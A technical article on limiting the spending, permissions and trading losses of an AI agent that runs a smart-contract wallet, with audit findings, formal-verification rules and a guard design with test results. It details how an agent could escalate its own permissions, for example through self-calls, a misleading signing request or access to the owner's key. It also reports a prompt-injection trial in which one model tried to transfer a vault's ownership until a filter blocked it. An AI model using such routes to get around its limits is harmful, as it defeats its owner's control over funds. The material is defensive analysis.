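| Start | `agentExecute`, aimed at USDC or at the account | The agent's key permits both |
| 1 | `revokeKey`, `setCaps`, `installModule`, `setOwner`, `upgradeToAndCall` and the rest, with the account as caller | `agentExecute` can make the account call itself |
| 2 | Any call to any contract, with the account as caller | The agent can install a module that makes the account do this |
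| 3 | Nothing | The set already includes every call the account can make |

The review fails at the first pass, which adds `setCaps`. The attack first raises the caps to 1,000,000 USDC, then transfers the balance in a second operation. Raising the caps moves no money, so the counter doesn't increase. An ordinary test that called `setCaps` from the agent's own address would have missed this, because the function correctly rejects that caller.

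The fix is to remove the account from the allowlist and let the agent's key call `revokeKey` directly. The set then starts with `revokeKey` and `agentExecute` with USDC as its target. The first pass adds the USDC functions that the agent may call. The second pass adds nothing, because the USDC contract doesn't call the recipient of a transfer. The set therefore contains no function that loosens the bound.

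An agent can also change its limit through another contract. A module that serves many accounts usually stores settings for each one and identifies an account by its address. If the module that stores the agent's cap is on the allowlist, the agent can have the account call that module and raise the cap. A ban on self-calls does not prevent this, because the account never calls itself. The allowlist has to exclude the modules too.

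An agent may also be able to widen its permissions by using two modules together. Ackee Blockchain's *Safe Social Recovery Module* describes a June 2024 audit of a module that restores access to a Safe account when its owners lose their keys. The most serious finding, rated medium, was that other modules could be used to gain ownership of the wallet. A reviewer who examines each module separately can easily miss this kind of problem.

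### Two properties that cover every sequence of calls

Once reviewers have checked the places identified in the table, a proof can confirm the result. The proof must establish two properties, both covering a whole operation that the agent authorises, including all nested calls.

1. No agent operation loosens a value that determines the bound.
2. No agent operation enlarges the agent's permissions, meaning the set of calls that the agent and its accomplices can get executed.

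Both must hold in every state where the agent's current permissions, P, are no wider than P₀, the permissions the owner originally set.

The two properties cover every sequence of operations by induction. Before the agent's first operation, the bound is as the owner set it and P equals P₀. Suppose that after n operations the bound is no looser than at the start and P still lies within P₀. If the next operation uses a call outside P, it fails and doesn't change the bound or P. Otherwise, both properties apply because P lies within P₀. By the first, the bound is still no looser than at the start, and by the second, P still lies within P₀. The same is therefore true after n + 1 operations, and so after any number.

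Neither property is enough alone. Suppose the agent can make itself a guardian in a recovery module, and the reviewer forgot to list the guardians. Becoming a guardian changes nothing in the table, so the first property holds for that operation, even though the agent can then replace the owner a week later. The second property fails as soon as the agent becomes a guardian. But an agent that could call `setCaps` from the beginning gains no permission by calling it, so only the first property catches that mistake.

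Some accounts make changes through a timelock, a contract that executes a scheduled call only after a waiting period. If the agent can schedule a higher cap, doing so leaves the current cap unchanged but gives the agent a call that will succeed after the wait. The proof should count that call as a permission from the moment the agent schedules it.

The owner may deliberately loosen the bound, and the induction then starts again from the new state. However, an operation that the owner has signed but nobody has submitted belongs in P if the agent can obtain and submit it. A guard is a contract that checks a Safe's transactions and can block them. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, a specification for an extension to Safe accounts, warns that removing a guard exposes old signatures. Before the owner removes a guard, a reviewer should look for signed transactions that only the guard was blocking.

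### Writing the properties as rules

Certora's *Formal Verification of OpenZeppelin* (2022) contains useful models for both properties. One rule concerns the minimum delay in OpenZeppelin's timelock. In simplified form, it reads:

```
delayBefore = minDelay
call any function f
if minDelay != delayBefore:
    assert caller == the timelock itself
```

Because the rule applies to "any function", the developer doesn't have to guess which functions write the delay. If someone adds a function later, the same rule will cover it the next time the Prover runs.

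Copying the last line for an agent's cap would be a mistake. In the allowlist example, the agent raised its cap through a self-call, so the caller of `setCaps` was the account itself and the rule would have passed. The rule for an agent has to start from the operation the agent signs:

```
capBefore = cap
execute any operation signed only by the agent's key
assert cap <= capBefore
```

Certora's rules for OpenZeppelin's roles show that `grantRole` fails if the caller lacks the right to grant the role. They test only `grantRole` and `revokeRole`, so a contract could pass even if another function also granted roles. In the same work, a rule for ERC-1155, a standard for contracts that manage several kinds of token, closes this kind of gap for approvals by showing that only `setApprovalForAll` can change them. An agent's permissions need both kinds of rule, one to show that only the expected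 functions can change them and one to show that those functions fail when the agent calls them.

Certora states that the Prover would not detect a violation in the timelock that occurs only when a loop runs more than three times. With the same setting, a proof about an agent's account could miss a batch whose fourth call raised the spending cap.

### Self-calls in Alchemy's account

The Alchemy audit that found the approval flaw, MSCA-1, also found two ways in which self-calls granted too much access. In MSCA-3, Belenkov and colleagues describe a module that protected the account's owner-only functions. It accepted calls from the owners and from the account itself, apparently so that an owner could remove the module and install a replacement in one batch.

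However, other modules, including the session-key module, could make the account call outside contracts, and nothing stopped them from targeting the account itself. An agent whose session key could call any contract could therefore call `upgradeToAndCall` on the account and replace its code.

Belenkov and colleagues list three settings that let a session key make self-calls: an allowlist that includes the account, a denylist that omits it, or no list at all. The denylist problem is the easiest to miss, because an owner who blocks other dangerous contracts may not think to block the account itself.

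Alchemy changed the function that modules use to make external calls so that it rejects the account as a target. The auditors also suggested adding a single built-in function for replacing the owner module, so that the module would no longer need to trust self-calls, but Alchemy did not rework that part.

MSCA-4 was a logic error in how the account handled calls that arrive outside an ERC-4337 operation. Modules attach a check for such calls to each of the account's functions, and the account should reject a call if the function has no check. The code comments gave two exceptions, which were the account's calls to its own `installPlugin` and `upgradeToAndCall`. For an exception, the code should have required both that the caller was the account and that the function was one of these two, but a misplaced "or" let the account call any of its functions that had no check.

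One of them was `executeWithSessionKey`, which makes payments under a session key's permissions. An owner could run it for any key without that key's signature. The auditors noted that owners control the keys' limits anyway. The flaw would have mattered more if an agent could make self-calls, because an agent with a limit of 10 USDC could have spent another key's 1,000 USDC. Alchemy corrected the condition as the auditors recommended.

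### Changes that someone else makes

An agent's permissions can also grow without any action by the agent. MSCA-2, the second of the two findings rated high, came from a mistake in calculating where to store each session key's permissions. The location depended on the account's address and the key's number. The code put a four-byte label in front of the number twice and then kept only 32 bytes, which cut off the number's last four bytes. Keys were numbered upwards from zero, so the first 4.29 billion differed only in those four bytes. In practice, all of an account's keys shared one permission record.

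Suppose an owner gives the agent a limit of 100 USDC and later gives a bookkeeper's key a limit of 5,000. The agent's limit is now 5,000 too. Neither of the two properties fails, because the owner made the change and the agent did nothing. Catching the error requires a third rule, that changing one key's record leaves every other key's record unchanged. Certora's work on OpenZeppelin includes similar rules, such as one showing that granting a role to one account does not affect another's roles. An ordinary test with two keys would also have caught the error. In their demonstration, the auditors set a required paymaster for one key and found that the other key's had changed as well. Alchemy removed the extra label.

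In MSCA-6, one module could allow calls that another module was designed to block. Session keys were supposed to work only through ERC-4337 operations, where the account checks the key's signature. The session-key module attached no check to direct calls to `executeWithSessionKey`, because the account would reject calls without one. But any other module could attach its own check to those calls, including one that always passed. If an owner installed such a module, anyone could use the account's session keys without a signature and spend up to the keys' limits.

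The reviewer's table should have included a row for the missing check, because it was a stored setting with the value "none" that `installPlugin` could write. Alchemy added code that makes every direct call to this function fail. That protects session keys, but other modules that rely on a missing check have the same weakness. Alchemy said it would consider the general problem in future versions.

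Removing a hostile module may be harder than installing it. Under MSCA-5, a module could attach always-failing code to the function that uninstalls modules, and the owner could then not remove it, even with the option to force removal. Alchemy added this to its documented risks. If an agent persuades the owner to install such a module, it may therefore keep whatever permissions the module gives it.

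### A second route to the same function

Version 2 of Alchemy's account had a more serious failure. NIST's *CVE-2025-46834 Detail*, a May 2025 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a module meant to restrict each session key to an allowlist of contracts. An operation can reach the account's `execute` and `executeBatch` functions either directly or through ERC-4337's optional `executeUserOp`, but the module did not check the `executeUserOp` route.

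Any session key could therefore call any contract. According to NIST, the key's holder could transfer out all the account's tokens, remove every restriction on the key, or replace more powerful keys with ones the holder controlled. This one unchecked route made all three claims about a spending limit false. GitHub rated the flaw as medium, at 6.6 out of 10, so a reviewer who reads only a product's critical findings would have missed it.

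Alchemy fixed the flaw by changing the code. To find similar flaws, a developer can specify that no call the account makes on the agent's authority goes to a contract outside the allowlist. To verify this property, a tool has to check every route to `execute`, including routes the developer has forgotten. A property about one function would have missed the second route, as the module did.

### Delegatecall and guards

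If the agent can make the account delegatecall a contract of its choice, the account fails the review. The called contract's code runs on the account's data, so it can write every value in the table, including those that no ordinary function can change. The few safe exceptions are delegatecalls that cannot leave lasting changes. For example, Safe Foundation's *Fallback Handler* describes a `simulate` function that makes a delegatecall and then reverts its effects.

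Safe's *Smart Account Guard Tutorial* shows how to build a guard that blocks delegatecalls. It also explains that a Safe accepts two types of transaction, those its owners sign and those a module sends. An agent usually acts through a module, so the guard has to cover module transactions. Optimism's specification states that its timelock does not apply to them. An owner who relied on that timelock for a two-day warning would get none if the agent's module changed the agent's limit or permissions.

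The guard's address also belongs in the table, because anyone who can replace the guard can disable it. Safe's *Smart Account Reference* says that `setGuard` works only through a Safe transaction and that passing it the zero address turns the guard off. It also warns that a faulty guard can block all of a Safe's transactions, which would harm the owner as well as the agent.

### Signatures made for another account

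The agent may also be able to widen its permissions by reusing a signature that the owner made for a different purpose. Suppose one owner key controls a test account holding 20 USDC and a main account holding 50,000 USDC. The owner signs a message that gives the agent a limit of 10,000 USDC on the test account. If the main account's `isValidSignature` function checks only that the owner signed the message, the agent can reuse the signature there to get the same limit.

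As with permits, the owner's signature should cover the account's address and the chain ID. Trail of Bits recommends using EIP-712, a standard format for signed data, for this. The tests should confirm that a valid signature fails on another account, on another chain, and after the owner's key or the replay number changes.

In a Safe, the code for `isValidSignature` is in the fallback handler, a separate contract that handles calls the account's own code doesn't recognise. Safe's standard handler ties each message to the Safe that calls the handler. But a different handler could accept any signature, so Ackee Blockchain Security's *Safe Smart Account Audit Summary* says that the owners must trust the handler they attach. A review of a Safe must also check that the agent can't change the handler's address.

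### ERC-7702 accounts

ERC-7702, also called EIP-7702, lets an ordinary Ethereum account use a smart contract's code while keeping its address. The holder of the account's private key signs an authorisation naming the contract, and from then on the account runs that contract's code. This lets an owner add session keys and spending limits to an existing account.

Under ERC-7702, an account's original key keeps all its power. Hauser (2026), in *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement*, proves that a blockchain cannot enforce a restriction against the holder of the controlling key, for example on collateral for a loan, if that key can always authorise a change that weakens the restriction. This applies to ERC-7702 because Ethereum itself processes each new authorisation, so the code currently attached to the account cannot block it.

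No code on the account can limit the original key. This is mostly good for the owner, who should be able to lift the agent's limit, but it means the agent must never hold that key. Rotating the keys that the contract's code recognises does not reduce the original key's power, so a thief who copied it would still control the account.

*EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) shows in experiments that a single malicious authorisation lets an attacker's code take over an account. If the authorisation has a chain ID of zero, the attacker can use it on several networks. *Who Swept My ETH?* (2026), a study of contracts that forward a victim's ether to a thief, notes that anyone who has the signed authorisation can submit it. The reviewer should therefore treat an ERC-7702 authorisation as a way to change the implementation address, and check that the agent can neither sign one nor obtain one from the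 owner.

Smart-account code often has an `initialize` function that records the first owner during setup. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker who sees the new authorisation can call this function first and become the owner. It recommends that the function accept a call only if the call comes from the account itself and no owner exists yet. The second condition also protects against an agent that later gains the ability to make self-calls, because that agent would meet the first condition.

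Existing account code may be incompatible with ERC-7702, as Ackee Blockchain Security found with the version of Safe it reviewed in spring 2025.

### What Certora proved for Safe

Safe has some of the most extensive published verification of any smart account, and much of it concerns the values in the reviewer's table. The test-coverage service Coveralls (2023) reproduces a record of code changes from June 2023. The record includes a proof that only `setGuard` can change a Safe's guard, rules about which functions may change the fallback handler, and an invariant for the implementation address, which Safe calls the singleton.

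These rules identify which functions can make changes, but a review of an agent's permissions must also find out who can make a Safe call those functions. Modules matter most here. Ackee Blockchain Security notes that they can execute arbitrary transactions from the Safe, so the owners must trust every module they attach. Even if a proof shows that only `setGuard` changes the guard, an agent's module could still call `setGuard` through the Safe. The module therefore needs its own proof that it never passes on such a call.

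The 2023 record also mentions "an optimistic assumption about DELEGATECALL". This presumably means the proofs assume that code run through delegatecall does not change the relevant values. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because a Safe's owners may legitimately run any code this way, but the reviewer then has to show separately that the agent cannot cause a delegatecall.

Another set of rules covers the module that lets a Safe accept ERC-4337 operations. In Safe's description of them, copied by Coveralls (2023) in December, the first rule, `onlyEntryPointCallable`, verifies that only the EntryPoint can call the module's validation function and its two execution functions. A second rule requires validation always to check the signatures. A third is meant to show that the module makes the Safe act only from within those three functions.

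Together, these rules prevent anyone from skipping validation by calling the module directly. They do little to restrict an agent that holds a valid key, because anyone can send operations to the EntryPoint, and the agent's would pass through the approved functions like any other. The agent's limits would depend on what the signature check accepts and what other code examines the call.

The later work on version 1.5.0 was broader. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) reports that Certora formally verified and manually audited more than 40 contracts between 10 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. Certora says it verified all the properties and found several medium- and low-severity issues. Coveralls (2025) lists the specification files, which cover execution, initial set-up, message hashes, fallback handlers, and guards for both owner and module transactions. Certora made small changes to the code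 so that the Prover could handle it, and explained them in its audit report.

Ackee Blockchain Security then spent 20 working days on Safe in April and May 2025, including six on fuzzing. Through fuzzing, it found a flaw that earlier audits and formal verification had missed. An attacker could create a user's new Safe without running a follow-up call that the user had requested. If the user had meant that call to install a guard or set an agent's limit, the new Safe would have lacked that protection. The flaw was in the contract that creates Safes and did not affect existing ones. The Safe team removed the vulnerable function and said nobody had exploited it.

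### Tools that search for access-control flaws

Various tools search code for missing or faulty permission checks without needing a specification from the developer, but early results were poor. *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2019) tested nine tools on contracts with 19 known access-control flaws. Five of the tools found none, the best found four, and all nine together found five.

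*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) estimated how often automated tools could detect flaws found in professional audits. In one set of 53 access-control flaws, dynamic tools, which run the code, could catch 43 per cent, and static tools, which only examine it, could catch 6 per cent. In a second set of 17, the figures were 18 and 12 per cent. Static tools can be expected to score low because a function that lets a bookkeeper withdraw money looks much the same whether or not the owner intended it. To detect the flaw, a tool needs to know who is supposed to have access.

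Newer tools use language models to infer this. *Trace* (2025) combines a language model with conventional program analysis. On 5,000 recent Ethereum contracts, 89.2 per cent of its access-control warnings were correct, compared with 55.9 per cent for the best older tool and an average of 25.1 per cent for older tools. In 83 real code repositories, it found 40 flaws and raised about six false alarms, a precision of 87.0 per cent. Its warnings are therefore worth reading, but these figures do not measure how many flaws it missed, which is what a reviewer most needs to know to rule out escalation.

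Other recent comparisons give no reason to rely on a clean result from an analysis tool. In *NFTDELTA* (2026), most of the five tools tested failed to report the permission flaws in 15 contracts, though the sample is small and the comparison comes from the developers of a rival tool. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) tested six widely used tools on 653 real contracts for re-entrancy, arithmetic errors and functions that can destroy a contract. These flaws are easier to recognise than a misplaced permission, but the tools' F1 scores, which combine missed flaws and false alarms, still ranged from 31.2 to 94.6 per cent.

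The flaws in Alchemy's account would be especially hard to find this way, because most of them came from interactions between modules whose checks looked reasonable separately. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the Alchemy audit and concludes that no formal verification tools exist for reasoning about how agents' permission policies combine. General tools such as the Certora Prover can still check the two properties for a particular account and its modules, but the reviewer has to write the rules and decide which contracts to include.

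### Credentials outside the chain

Anyone who can produce the owner's signature has the owner's permissions on the chain. An agent that can read the owner's private key can therefore do everything the owner can, without breaking any limit on its own session key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* presents narrowly scoped authority as the alternative to trusting an agent with a master private key, but this works only if the master key is stored where the agent can't reach it.

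Agents often run with broad access to a computer, so the reviewer should extend the table beyond the contracts.

| What the agent can reach | What it gains | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Files, backups or environment variables containing the owner's key or recovery phrase | Every owner operation | Search the machine using the agent's own access rights |
| A browser with the owner's wallet unlocked | Owner operations while the wallet stays unlocked | Keep the owner's wallet on another device |
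| The requests that the owner approves | Any operation it can mislead the owner into signing | Show the decoded calls on a device the agent can't alter |
| The email account or phone used for recovery | A new owner key | Compare the recovery contacts with the agent's accounts |
| The code repository for account upgrades | New account code after the next upgrade | Require someone else to approve and compare each release |

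Reviewers can easily overlook approval requests because the owner remains in control at every step. Suppose the agent runs low on USDC and asks the owner to sign a batch described as "add 200 USDC to the data budget". The batch contains the transfer but also a call to `setCaps`. Once the owner signs, the cap change is a valid owner operation, which neither of the two properties forbids.

If the agent has ever had access to the owner's key, moving the key elsewhere is not enough, because the agent may have copied it and copying leaves no trace on the chain. On most smart accounts, the owner can register a new key and remove the old one. On an ERC-7702 account, the original key can't be removed, so the owner has to move the money to a new account.

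## Bounding losses from trades and changing market conditions

The data-buying agent never trades, so a cap on what it sends is a reasonable cap on what its owner can lose. For a trading agent, a cap on what it sends is far too loose a limit on losses. Suppose an owner with 100,000 USDC lets an agent move up to half of it into ether each day. The agent needs a daily cap of 50,000 USDC, but it could then pay that full amount into an accomplice's exchange and get nothing back. The counter records the same amount for the honest purchase and the theft. To hold the loss to a few hundred dollars, the contract has to check how much ether the owner receives in return.

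### Minimum outputs and other post-conditions

On Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts, traders swap tokens with a pool instead of with each other. In the simplest kind of pool, each swap keeps the product of the two balances constant. If a pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 400 ether, ether costs 2,500 USDC. Ignoring fees, an agent that pays 10,000 USDC receives 3.96 ether instead of 4, because its purchase raises the price.

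An outsider who sees this swap waiting can make it much worse for the agent through what traders call a sandwich. The outsider first buys ether with 200,000 USDC, which raises the price, so the agent gets only 2.75 ether for its 10,000 USDC. The outsider then sells the ether back and makes about 3,000 USDC.

Uniswap's *Swaps* describes the usual protection, a minimum output that the trader sets in advance. This minimum is a simple post-condition. If the agent's swap requires at least 3.92 ether, the sandwich attack makes the swap fail and the agent keeps its USDC.

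However, whoever writes the swap chooses its minimum output, and a hostile agent will choose zero. The minimum also covers only one asset in one swap, so a batch could make a fair swap and then transfer 500 USDC to an accomplice without affecting the swap's output. The owner therefore needs a post-condition that covers the whole account and that the agent doesn't choose.

A smart account can compare its balances before and after the calls it makes, but it can't check them over the rest of the transaction, when an accomplice could use a new approval to spend the account's tokens. *Transaction Monitoring of Smart Contracts* (2022) proves that blockchains at the time could not run checks over a whole transaction.

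*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) is a draft proposal to change Ethereum so that such checks can run after everything else in a transaction. One of its warnings also applies to ordinary post-conditions. If a check looks up a price after the calls have run, those calls may have changed it. Forshtat and colleagues recommend taking minimum amounts and prices from data fixed at signing, or from values recorded before the transaction.

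### Changes between the check and the transaction

Many wallets simulate a transaction and show the result before the user signs. *WalletProbe* (2025) found that all ten wallet extensions with this feature could show a result different from the one on the chain. The extensions simulate each transaction alone, so they miss the effects of earlier transactions in the same block.

Ghosh calls such a change "state drift". An attacker can cause it by running a sandwich attack, replacing the code of a pool they control, or raising the transfer fee of a token they own. A list of permitted contracts doesn't help if the contract that changes is on the list.

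Proof-Gated Signing addresses this by turning the result of a simulation into post-conditions that the account enforces. The agent proposes a batch to a guard, an off-chain program that controls the signing key. The guard either refuses the batch or signs it together with the post-conditions.

### A formula for the value lost

For each asset a in the account, let Δₐ be the change in its balance, which is negative if the balance falls, and let pₐ be its price. Let πₐ be the amount that the guard credits as a payment to payees the owner has approved. The loss L and the traded value V are:

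L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

L is the value that left the account and neither came back as another asset nor went to an approved payee. V is all the value sent out except approved payments. For a payment of 1,000 USDC to an approved payee, Δ is −1,000 and π is 1,000, so L and V are both zero.

A batch satisfies the value policy if:

L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ Wₘₐₓ

Here s is the share of the traded value that a batch may lose, f is a small fixed amount, W is the loss so far in the session, and Wₘₐₓ is the session's budget. In Ghosh's tests, s was 3 per cent, f was 25 dollars and Wₘₐₓ was 5,000 dollars.

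Separate rules cover harms that the formula misses. The guard rejects any batch that sends value to an ordinary account not on the payee list, leaves an untrusted spender with an approval, changes the owner of a contract that the account owns, or moves tokens for which it has no price.

### One trade, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes swapping 10,000 USDC for ether. The guard's price source lists USDC at $1 and ether at $2,500, and the guard allows for an error of 0.5 per cent in each price.

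1. The guard runs the batch on a copy of the chain's current state and records the effects. The account loses 10,000 USDC and gains 3.96 ether.
2. It refuses the batch if the simulation fails or the effects break one of the separate rules.
3. An SMT solver searches the price band for prices at which these effects violate the value policy. The worst case is USDC at 1.005 dollars and ether at 2,487.50. The loss is then 10,050 − 9,850.50 = 199.50 dollars, and the policy permits 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = 326.50. The solver finds no violation.
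4. The guard sets a lower bound, c, on each balance change. The account may lose no more than 10,000 USDC and must gain at least 3.9204 ether, which is 99 per cent of the simulated amount. No other tracked balance may fall.
5. The solver searches again, this time over every price in the band and every outcome within the bounds. With 3.9204 ether and the worst prices, the loss is 298 dollars, which is still permitted.
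6. The guard signs a call to the account's `executeChecked` function. The account records its balances, runs the batch, checks the bounds and cancels everything if one of them fails.

A sandwich attack that left the account with 2.75 ether would fail the last check. If the price moved slightly and the account received 3.93 ether, the swap would go through.

The 1 per cent tolerance in step 4 can make a batch fail step 5 even though its simulated result is acceptable. If the simulation had returned 3.93 ether, the loss at the worst prices would be 274 dollars without the tolerance and 372 dollars with it. The guard would then drop the tolerance and require the full 3.93 ether. It refuses a batch only if the batch still fails step 5 without the tolerance.

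Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case always combines extreme prices with the lowest permitted balances, and a short program could check those combinations. The solver would be more useful for a policy with related prices or limits across several assets. The solver also returns the prices and outcome that break the policy, so the agent or owner can see why the guard refused.

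### What the theorem guarantees

The solver's second search establishes this statement:

For every p in the band and every Δ ≥ c: L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W + L(Δ, p) ≤ Wₘₐₓ

Here Δ ≥ c means that every balance change meets its lower bound. By the theorem, if the solver has established this and `executeChecked` then completes, the actual balance changes satisfy the policy at every price in the band. This holds whatever happened on the chain after the simulation. The theorem also guarantees that payees received at least the credited amounts, that checked approvals are within their caps, and that the account's contracts keep their owners.

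The account checks the bounds in the same transaction as the batch, so if the call completes, Δ ≥ c. The solver's statement uses V(c, p), the traded value at the lower bounds, whereas the policy uses the actual traded value, which may be smaller. But each dollar a balance gains above its bound reduces L by a dollar and reduces sV by at most s dollars. Since s is less than 1, L − sV is largest when every balance is at its bound, which is the case the solver has already checked.

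The theorem depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the guard can sign for the account | The agent calls the account directly and skips every check |
| The guard and `executeChecked` have no relevant errors | The account enforces the wrong bounds, or none |
| True prices lie within the band | A swap at a bad price looks fair |
| Tracked tokens report balances truthfully | A token reports a deposit that never arrived |
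| The policy reflects what the owner wants | The guard correctly enforces the wrong limit |

The price assumption can fail without an attack. If ether fell to 2,000 dollars while the guard still used 2,500, the swap of 10,000 USDC for 3.96 ether would pass and lose 2,080 dollars.

Key custody needs the kind of review described in the previous section. The account in Ghosh's tests also has an unguarded `execute` function, which the guard uses for simulations from the agent's key. In a real deployment, the agent must not be able to call it. Ghosh leaves enforcing this through an ERC-4337 validation rule to future work.

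The guarantee doesn't cover assets that the guard doesn't track, such as collectible tokens, or permits that the account signs off-chain. The guard checks ether sent from inside other contracts only in the simulation, so a contract that behaves differently afterwards could evade that check.

### Results on scripted attacks

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios: ten variants each of 14 families of attacks and 12 families of harmless activity. An attack counted as harmful if, with no defence, more than a dollar reached attackers or was destroyed, or a vault changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's policy.

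| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Value taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

In 50 of the attacks, the chain's state changed between the check and the transaction. Simulation alone missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40, its only failures, and stopped the other ten only because the pool that changed its code was not on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, attackers gained nothing from any of the 50.

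The account cancelled 40 of those transactions. Ten of them were payments in a token whose owner set the transfer fee to zero before the check and then raised it to between 30 and 90 per cent. The account sent the expected amount, so its balance looked right, and only the check on what the payee received stopped the payment. All ten attacks succeeded when Ghosh removed that check.

In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction but found no profitable sandwich attack that satisfied them. Without the guard, the same attacker took between 13,300 and 32,300 dollars each time. The guard's success in these ten depends on the 1 per cent tolerance and on the pools' 0.3 per cent fee, which the attacker pays twice. In a deeper pool or with a looser tolerance, an attacker might take up to roughly the tolerance, which at 1 per cent is 500 dollars on a 50,000-dollar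 swap.

The checks added a median of 41,100 gas to a batch, or 46 per cent. That costs about a dollar at 2,500 dollars per ether and a gas price of 10 gwei.

These results are better evidence of which mechanism stops which attack than of how often the system would work in practice. Ghosh, the sole author, designed both the attacks and the defence. Ghosh simplified the pools, kept the guard's prices fixed, and did not replay real thefts or measure how often real transactions drift. A rerun reproduced all 1,300 results, but it used the same code and scenarios. No independent test or reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

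*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the closest parallel design. The agent must supply a proof for each action, for example that a payment and its possible fees stay within a total budget. A small program checks the proof before the action can run. The proof has to cover every response that a model of the outside service allows. For a swap, that model would need to include an enforced minimum output, because no proof could rule out a large loss if the exchange could return nothing.

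### Language models as reviewers and agents

Ghosh also tested whether a language model could replace the guard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the user's task and the proposed calls in 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. It prevented 58.3 per cent of the attacks, compared with 93.3 per cent for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios.

The model detected some risks that the guard did not check for. It refused all five swaps that were vulnerable to a sandwich attack, because their minimum output was zero. But it approved every deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money to another blockchain. The calls looked just like legitimate deposits.

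Giving the model the simulation results did not raise its overall prevention rate. With the results, it caught all five fake exchange pools, up from one without them. But it also approved all five pools whose code the attacker later replaced, up from two, because the simulation had run before the replacement. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that accurate simulation results can mislead a reviewer if the code changes afterward.

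In a separate trial, Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Both ignored a false invoice and a promoted fake pool, and neither paid a fee demanded in a tool's output. Opus also declined to claim a malicious airdrop (a supposed gift of tokens) or transfer ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying both, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the attempts.

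Both models proposed the deposit into the fake bridge, and the guard blocked it because the account would get nothing back. The guard would block a real bridge for the same reason unless the owner had approved it as a destination. The trial was small, and the models had information that they were on a test network, which may have made them more cautious. But it suggests that a model that can detect a suspicious instruction can still be deceived by a fraudulent service that looks legitimate.

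### Slow drains and the period limit

The nine harmful scenarios that Proof-Gated Signing did not prevent all belonged to one family, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps through a pool that paid 98.5 per cent of a fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8 per cent, less than the 3 per cent the policy allowed. The session budget limited the losses to between 4,530 and 4,760 dollars.

No check on a single trade can distinguish a deliberate loss from an honest trade at a poor price, and without a budget the losses add up quickly. An agent that swapped its whole balance 100 times at a loss of 1.8 per cent each time would lose 84 per cent of its money. The policy also allows a fixed loss of 25 dollars, the f in L ≤ sV + f, so an agent could pay 25 dollars for nothing and still comply. About 200 such batches would use up a 5,000-dollar budget.

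The budget applies to one session, so an agent that can start a session every day could lose 35,000 dollars in a week. The guard seems to keep the running total in its own software, since `executeChecked` takes no budget or total. If so, before the guard signs a second batch while the first is still waiting to run, it must reserve enough of the budget to cover the first batch's largest possible loss. Otherwise, both batches could spend the same remaining budget.

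Approved payments don't count towards the loss. Ghosh's policy caps payments to each payee, at 20,000 dollars in one case, but the cap as defined appears to apply to each batch separately. If so, a payee who colluded with the agent could collect 20,000 dollars repeatedly.

The contract therefore still needs a limit on the amount sent per period, which also limits trading losses when combined with the bound on each trade. If an agent may only sell USDC, up to 100,000 a day, and each sale can lose at most 3 per cent, it can lose about 3,000 dollars a day, or twice that if it trades just before and just after the limit resets. The fixed loss allowance of 25 dollars per sale would have to be set to zero, because the agent could otherwise split the 100,000 USDC into 4,000 sales and lose all of it.

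The investment-fund platform Enzyme enforces an on-chain limit on trading losses over time. A fund with a 10 per cent tolerance can lose 10 per cent in one trade, after which the allowance refills at a constant rate over seven days, as in a leaky bucket. A manager who uses the full allowance at the start of a week and the refill as it accrues can therefore cause up to 20 per cent of cumulative slippage that week. The limit's stated purpose is to slow a malicious manager enough for investors to notice and leave.

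A limit on losses also depends on valuing assets correctly. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Sulu Extensions XV Smart Contracts* (2024) reviewed new contracts for Enzyme, including another limit on losses over time. The auditors found that a manager could have put a fund's money into a token that came from a trusted factory but was backed by the manager's own malicious contract. Enzyme fixed this by accepting only markets listed on a register.

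Spark, which moves funds between lending services and exchanges, assumes an attacker may fully control its trading key. It relies on rate limits, slippage limits and an emergency freeze to bound the damage. ChainSecurity's *GroveLabs GroveALMController 2 Audit* examined a system adapted from Spark's and found that the slippage check meant to restrain this key was ineffective for Uniswap v3. ChainSecurity's *Grove ALM Controller* adds that a mismatched pool could cause incorrect rate-limit accounting, and that the developers resolved all the reported issues. A reviewer should therefore try as hard to break post-conditions as spending counters, for example by running a swap that returns almost nothing.

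### The cost to honest trading

A budget that counts ordinary fees and price changes as losses will eventually stop an honest agent too. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine transactions across three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. The guard blocked four more because they moved the price too far, and the other four would have failed anyway.

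Those figures assume that other traders restore the pools' prices after each transaction. Without that, only 155 passed, because the pools' prices moved away from the guard's fixed prices and fair trades began to look like losses.

The guard must reserve enough of the budget to cover a trade at the worst prices in the band, so it blocks trades before the budget is fully used. Suppose an agent makes swaps of 100,000 USDC, each costing 300 dollars in fees. A budget of 5,000 dollars would cover the fees for 16 swaps. But each swap could lose about 1,300 dollars at the worst prices, so the guard blocks the fourteenth, when the agent has lost only 3,900 dollars.

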